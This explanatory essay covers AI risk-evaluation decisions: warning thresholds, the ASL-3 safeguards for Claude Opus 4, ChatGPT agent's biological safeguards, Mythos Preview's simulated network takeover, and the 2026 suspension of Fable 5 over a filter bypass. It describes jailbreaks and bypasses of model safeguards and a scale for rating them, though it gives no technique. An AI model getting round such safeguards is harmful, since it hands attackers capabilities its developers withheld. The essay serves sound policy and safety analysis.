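Suppose a company would be concerned if a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, and it will test again in three months. At METR's rate of doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon will grow by a factor of about 1.8 between tests. If the estimate could also be too low by a factor of 1.5, the company should set its warning threshold at about 15 hours. If the next test is six months away, the threshold should be about 8 hours, so testing more often lets the company avoid lowering the threshold.

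Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses the same idea. Its "alert thresholds" should flag a model that may reach a critical capability before the next risk assessment. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" becomes too small, the company may test more often or change the threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that the size of these buffers differs between developers' frameworks.

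A low warning threshold produces many false alarms, so the company should respond to a warning with steps that do little harm if the warning is false. More testing and temporary safeguards usually meet that standard, but canceling the model does not.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, without knowing whether the model needed them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The protections, called AI Safety Level 3, were for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in its announcement that the policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far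 below" that threshold, so an unclear result near the threshold led to more caution.

The most important result came from a small trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had judged that the risk would be acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8 and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

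The result was just below the lower limit. If the internet group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, a rough calculation puts the true ratio between about 1.4 and 4.4. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

Other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where a score below 50% would have ruled the danger out and one above 80% would have ruled it in. But it beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Deloitte's specialists found that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. It also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

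Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and with its ordinary protections. Sonnet 4's ratio in the trial was 1.70, and the same rough calculation gives an upper end of about 3.0. So the trial alone was not enough to clear it either, and Anthropic also relied on the model's weaker results elsewhere.

The precaution had drawbacks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the filters inevitably block some legitimate requests and require moderately more computing. To limit the damage to research, Anthropic created a system to exempt vetted organizations. It also put in place more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. It had begun preparing after its previous model, partly so that it could practice before it needed the protections. Without that preparation, it might have had only the two drastic options when the test results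 came in. Anthropic called the measures provisional and said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, operate websites and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the threshold for that level.

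The evidence showed a modest improvement over models that were already close to the threshold. The biosecurity group SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with it thought it could do days of research in minutes, but also that its mistakes could set a fairly experienced person back by months.

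OpenAI gave a good reason for acting on such a small change. "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor," the system card says, but several of them together can take a model across the threshold. A company that only compares each new model with the last one may never see a step large enough to cause concern.

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped people with no biology background learn more about making two biological agents. Participants took one quiz with search engines and another with ChatGPT agent. For one biological agent, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. For the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one. Participants also used a version with safeguards, so the result supports releasing the model with safeguards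 but is little help in deciding whether to remove them.

Here too, the caution affected harmless use. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's main monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety reported 25 cases where the product was needlessly cautious. UK AISI also found seven general methods of getting past the safeguards in early versions, all of which OpenAI says it fixed.

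Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the decision to Fortune (2025), and a colleague said releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. But a blog post, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had put in place the security controls that go with a "High" rating. Without that information, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had taken the whole precaution or only the part users could see.

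OpenAI soon took the same precaution with GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. The best later evidence about the fear behind both decisions is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the same summer and found no significant advantage for beginners. The safeguards may therefore have been unnecessary for those models. But the trial would not have justified removing them. In the running example, removal requires a likelihood ratio below 0.11, and the trial's ratio was 0.16 even against a model that triples a beginner's odds of success.

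If the models turned out to be harmless, that would not show that the companies had made a mistake. At a 10% prior, safeguards are the best choice even though they turn out to be unnecessary nine times out of ten.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted as though the model might be dangerous until they could show otherwise. People disagree about whether governments should do the same. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

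*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of prominent people asking for more evidence before governments regulate AI. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wants new rules only once we understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that the evidence should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy.

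The running example shows that applying one standard of proof to every action can rule out a better option. At the 10% prior, releasing the model with safeguards has an expected loss of 2.9, but neither of the following standards would allow it. If the company could restrict a model only after showing that it was more likely dangerous than safe, it would have to release the model without safeguards, for an expected loss of 10. If it could release a model in any form only after showing that the chance of danger was below 1.2%, it would have to hold the model, for an expected loss of 4.5.

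Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence can also prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since the documents may come up in court. If a company would report only 30% of the serious problems it finds, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 at best, which is weak evidence of safety. They also cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the tenth. By the calculation behind the rule of three, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

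They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those the tobacco and fossil fuel industries made to delay regulation. The comparison is a reason to check who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that the evidence about AI is already strong enough. Someone with a financial interest may still be right that a particular rule would do more harm than good.

Casper and colleagues' more useful point is their distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, such as releasing it. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess the risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing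 evidence.

The two sides disagree less on this point than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence only before highly committal policy, and a duty to report incidents commits a government to very little. Taking a model away from its users, as in the suspension of Claude Fable 5, is much more serious and needs more evidence.

People can still disagree about the measures in between. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model that didn't need it "practically negligible". That seems right for a form, but less so for an independent risk assessment that takes weeks. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do most of this. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if it persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based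 policy.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules of this kind. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one. Governments have since moved toward such rules. According to Bengio and colleagues, both the EU's AI Act and a newer California law, SB 53, require developers to share information about risks in some cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, also recommends that policymakers set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure".

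### Deciding before the results are in

The best time to decide how to treat an evaluation result is before anyone knows which side it will favor, because a company that wants to release a model can find a reason to dismiss almost any bad result. With Opus 4, someone who wanted to release it without extra protections could have pointed out that 2.53 is less than 2.8, while someone who wanted to delay it could have pointed out that each group had at most ten people.

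When safeguards are the default, all of the stronger test's value comes from holding models that fail. If the company explains away half of the failures, regardless of whether each model is dangerous, the test's value halves, from 1.24 to 0.62.

Many developers make "if-then commitments", such as a promise to add security and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that companies base these rules on what a model can do because its capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. When a rule is written in advance, engineers also know which safeguards to build, and outsiders can see whether the company kept its commitment.

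But a fixed rule depends on the quality of its test. Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for models that could automate AI research. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show it was below the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold now required judgments "more subjective than we would like", and promised a separate report on the risk of sabotage. AI News reports that the company now speaks of a "zone of ambiguity" around thresholds it had expected to be clear.

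Companies can also rewrite their own rules. On May 14, 2025, the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026 and replaced the fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a strong case for safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the levels were meant to bind the company, so that it would have to keep a burdensome promise or admit to breaking it. By July 8, Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of the policy.

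Some of these changes may have been sensible, since a company shouldn't follow a threshold that no longer measures anything. A company can keep most of the benefit of a fixed rule by deciding in advance what it will do if the evidence is unclear. For example, it could commit to keeping the safeguards on until the model passes a named test, and to applying any rule change only to models it has not yet begun to test. Someone outside the company would still have to check that it complied, and Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate developers' decisions to accept a risk before release.

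## Two government responses to quick evidence

Governments had few rules of this kind to follow when they responded to Anthropic's new models in the spring of 2026. In April, British testers found that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, and they responded mainly by advising possible victims. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release, and Anthropic took both models offline.

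### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. The company considered the model dangerous because it could find unknown flaws in software and link them into working attacks. It gave the model to selected companies through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers got similar tools. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the program began with 12 US companies and added about 40 more in consultation with US security agencies.

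UK AISI then published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look around to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

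Three successes in ten attempts leave the true success rate very uncertain. The Clopper-Pearson interval, the widest of those compared earlier, runs from about 7% to 65%. But the result almost rules out a very low rate. If the model succeeded in only 1% of attempts, the chance of three successes in ten would be

120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000, where 120 is the number of ways to choose which three attempts succeed. If the true rate were 10%, there would be a 7% chance of at least three successes, so ten attempts can't exclude a rate that low.

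For most decisions, the width of the interval hardly matters. Even at a success rate of 7%, someone who attacked 30 networks like this one would have an almost 90% chance of taking over at least one. The three completed attacks had already shown that the model could take over such a network.

The comparison with earlier models is less certain if one counts only completed attacks. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally able and completed three attacks between them in 20 attempts, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. But AISI also ran five other models with the same computing budget, and those five and Opus 4.6 completed no attacks in 40 attempts combined. If all seven models were equally able, the chance that all three successes would come from Mythos Preview's ten attempts is less than 1%. The average number of steps is further evidence because it also uses the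 failed attempts.

All ten attempts took place on the same network, so they show little about how often the model would succeed elsewhere. AISI acknowledged that this network had no defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies often use, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The model also failed a second simulation, an industrial control system named "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network there, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The tests also made the model look weaker than it was, because AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens and the model was still improving with more tokens up to that point.

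### What officials did about Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already restricted the model and consulted US security agencies before AISI published its test results, so neither step was a response to the published results. AISI itself responded by advising organizations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs. Following this advice takes little effort and is sensible even if the danger is smaller than the test suggested, so AISI didn't need strong evidence to give it.

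The American steps that followed were more specific, but no report links them to AISI's ten attempts. According to Herrera and Nolan, the US government approved a list of 111 organizations that could use the model, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), relying on the White House's account, reports that the administration threatened export controls around the start of June after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm at the government's request. The executive order of June 2, which included a voluntary testing period, also came after AISI's test. By then the US government had tested Mythos Preview itself, so it may have relied on results it never published.

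More attempts on the same network would have added little. If AISI had made 40 attempts and seen 12 successes, the interval would have narrowed to about 17% to 47%, and its advice would have been the same. It would have learned more by checking the records of the ten attempts and counting the actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. A few attempts on a network with working defenses would have been better still, because AISI was mainly unsure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

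In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because no other model had completed it.

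The retest also exposed a problem with the first result. The 3 in 10 seems to describe a weaker model than the one companies were already using. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners on April 7, and attributes the Cooling Tower successes to the stronger version. Repeating the test on the partners' version was probably the most useful quick check available in April, and it would have suggested more danger.

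In its review, published on June 11, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that the partners' version was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already found, and Epoch saw a clear jump on those.

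Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organizations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so they were searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. In tests by the security company XBOW, however, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, though earlier models were already good at finding them.

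### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and two press accounts, one by Herrera and Nolan and the other Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

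| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| June 12, after 5 p.m. | The Commerce Department imposes export controls |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all users |
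| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The controls banned access only by foreigners. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access counts as an export even inside the United States, and even if the person works for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

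Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that, according to a person close to Anthropic, the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that before the release, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak, which is a bypass that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

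Amazon's researchers found something narrower. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws in a way its filters should have prevented, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only publicly known flaws and ones they had planted. She called the government's response a misreading of the research.

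Officials gave several reasons for the controls. In the letter imposing them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official complained that the company's response had damaged trust. Sources told Fox Business that the government had told Anthropic that the release was the first test of the June 2 order.

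Anthropic disputed most of this. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything and said the first call included only the demand to withdraw the model, with no details. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic wrote that the government had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that if governments recalled models for bypasses this small, no leading company could release a new one.

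Anthropic's later tests supported the comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model that Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but some of the models belong to other companies, so anyone with the report could check it. Anthropic published no success rates, which is a more important gap because a model that finds a flaw once in 20 attempts is less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time.

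### Whether officials had other evidence

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also said the controls had not gone through a review by several agencies and had not needed one. He did not say what CAISI had found before June 12.

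According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the National Security Agency to check Amazon's finding, and the agency confirmed that users could get past the safeguards. This would have ruled out a mistake by Amazon. But confirming that a bypass works doesn't show what an attacker gains from it, which was the only point Anthropic disputed.

At least five other companies called officials on June 11 and 12. Fox Business reports that they too had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full abilities. That contradicts Moussouris's account of the Amazon report, and nobody has published the other companies' findings. If the companies were all passing on the same discovery, officials had only one piece of evidence.

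Some of the concerns were unrelated to the filters. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this during the dispute. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, because the growing list of Mythos users had damaged the agency's trust in Anthropic.

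These concerns would explain why the controls also covered Mythos 5. Partners were supposed to use Mythos 5's cyber abilities, so a hole in Fable 5's filters would not be a reason to cut off their access, but a suspicion that the wrong people had access would be. Officials therefore probably relied on more than Amazon's report, but outsiders can't tell how strong the other evidence was.

### Why a comparison with existing models matters

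The danger was that the bypass gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart from other models. If it did, the model would almost certainly find the known flaws in Amazon's test. But if older models can find them too, a minor bypass would produce the same result almost as often, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An official who believes that only Mythos can find such flaws will think the result very unlikely unless the bypass is serious.

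The table uses invented figures to show how much this changes. As in the GPT-4o example, the prior is 2%, and leaving a serious bypass open does 20 times as much harm as suspending a sound model, so suspension is justified if the chance of a serious bypass is above 4.8%. The last two rows assume that Mythos without its filters could solve half of a set of tasks that no older model can do.

| Result of using the bypass | Probability if it is serious | Probability if it is minor | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is serious |
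|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds known flaws that only Mythos can find | 90% | 5% | 18 | 27% |
| Finds known flaws that older models also find | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| Solves at least one of ten Mythos-only tasks | 99.9% | 1% | 100 | 67% |
| Solves none of the ten | 0.1% | 99% | 0.001 | below 0.01% |

The official should suspend the model if the comparison is unavailable, but leave it online if the comparison is available, because the same report then barely changes the probability.

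Someone with a greater fear of cyberattacks might still favor the suspension, but at a 2% prior, anyone who thinks a serious bypass is more than 49 times as bad as a needless suspension should have opposed the release from the start. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 lowers that threshold only to about 41, so with these figures, the report alone should turn approval into suspension only for someone whose estimate lies between 41 and 49. An official outside that range who approved the release and then supported the suspension must have had other evidence or rejected the comparison. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that officials were unmoved by Amodei's arguments because they felt they already had "proof".

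Anthropic's comparison doesn't prove the bypass was harmless. Amazon's researchers apparently tried it only on known and planted flaws, so their failure to find new ones shows little about what else the bypass could do. The comparison also measures only the danger this model adds. It won't reassure someone who thinks all the leading models already help attackers too much, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about other companies' models as well. But that concern would be a reason to restrict all of the models. An official told Axios that the government didn't consider the other models a national security threat, because they were below the level of Mythos.

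The check on older models takes hours, since Anthropic reported a first version of it on the day of the order. CAISI could have run it independently that night. It could also have tried the bypass on ten tasks that only Mythos can do. Epoch's review suggests these tasks should involve exploiting flaws rather than finding them. In the invented example, either result would have been enough to make the decision. Officials who feared an attack in the meantime could have asked Anthropic to block all security-related requests overnight, so that hundreds of millions of people could still use the model for everything else.

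### What 18 days offline cost

Nobody has published an estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors in its IPO prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and harm its reputation. FutureSearch estimated how the ban affected Anthropic's future value. In its pessimistic case, the company was worth about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after it ended, while the middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's figures and don't measure an actual loss.

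At the running example's loss of about 0.27 a week, 18 days offline would mean a loss of about 0.7, compared with 5 for permanently holding back a safe model. A short suspension therefore needs less evidence than a permanent ban, as long as it prevents most of the harm. But on June 12 neither Anthropic nor its customers knew this suspension would be short.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so for most tasks users lost only the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their work also had to switch without warning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British member of parliament who said hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI, a loss that could last much longer than the suspension.

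The suspension may also make evidence harder to get. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Other companies may also hesitate to share evidence. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking that their employer had "snitched" on Anthropic.

Some of the disruption continued after July 1. With the government's help, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* notes that security workers had already complained that the old filters blocked routine defensive work.

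The situation had changed by June 30, so the reversal alone does not show that the suspension was wrong. Anthropic had a new filter, CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards, and the company had promised the government earlier access to future models. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That leaves open whether the risks were greater on June 12. In the invented example, a 27% chance of a serious bypass is ample reason for a suspension, even though almost three in four such suspensions would turn out to be unnecessary.

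The better criticism is that officials could have learned much more on the first day but acted without waiting. Testing alone also makes it hard to explain how long the suspension lasted. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), published on June 27, reported that other agencies had already decided Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed. The extra days may have been justified if those two agencies had evidence that the others lacked, but if they were only slower, the delay prolonged the disruption without adding information.

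### A severity scale for bypasses

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating such findings with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Software companies have long had a standard way to rate the severity of ordinary security flaws, but there was nothing similar for ways around an AI model's safeguards. The early draft that Anthropic published asks four questions about a bypass:

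- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- Ease of weaponization: how little work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn about it?

Testers score each question and add the scores to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Testers can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it.

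If a bypass gives no capability gain, scoring stops and it gets level 0, however broad or easy to find it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output would get level 0.

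By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would also have been at level 0, since weaker models could do the same work. That rating is convenient for the company that wrote the draft, but the rule makes sense for the same reason that the comparison lowers the likelihood ratio. Officials who disagree can check the rating by looking for a task that the bypass makes possible and that no other available model can do.

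But a baseline that moves with the best available tools can miss small gains that add up. Suppose each new model's bypass lets attackers do 10% more than the best tool already available, and then becomes the baseline for the next one. Every bypass would get a low score for capability gain, but after ten models attackers could do about 2.6 times as much as at the start. OpenAI gave the same warning about small gains in biology when it released ChatGPT agent. Testers could reduce the problem by also comparing each bypass with the tools available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

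The scale doesn't include how likely a company is to fix a problem, which was one of the officials' main complaints. A government might reasonably respond more strongly to a minor bypass if the developer refuses to deal with it, since the next one may be worse. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. A government using the scale would still have to decide at which level it would order a suspension and who would confirm the score before the order takes effect.
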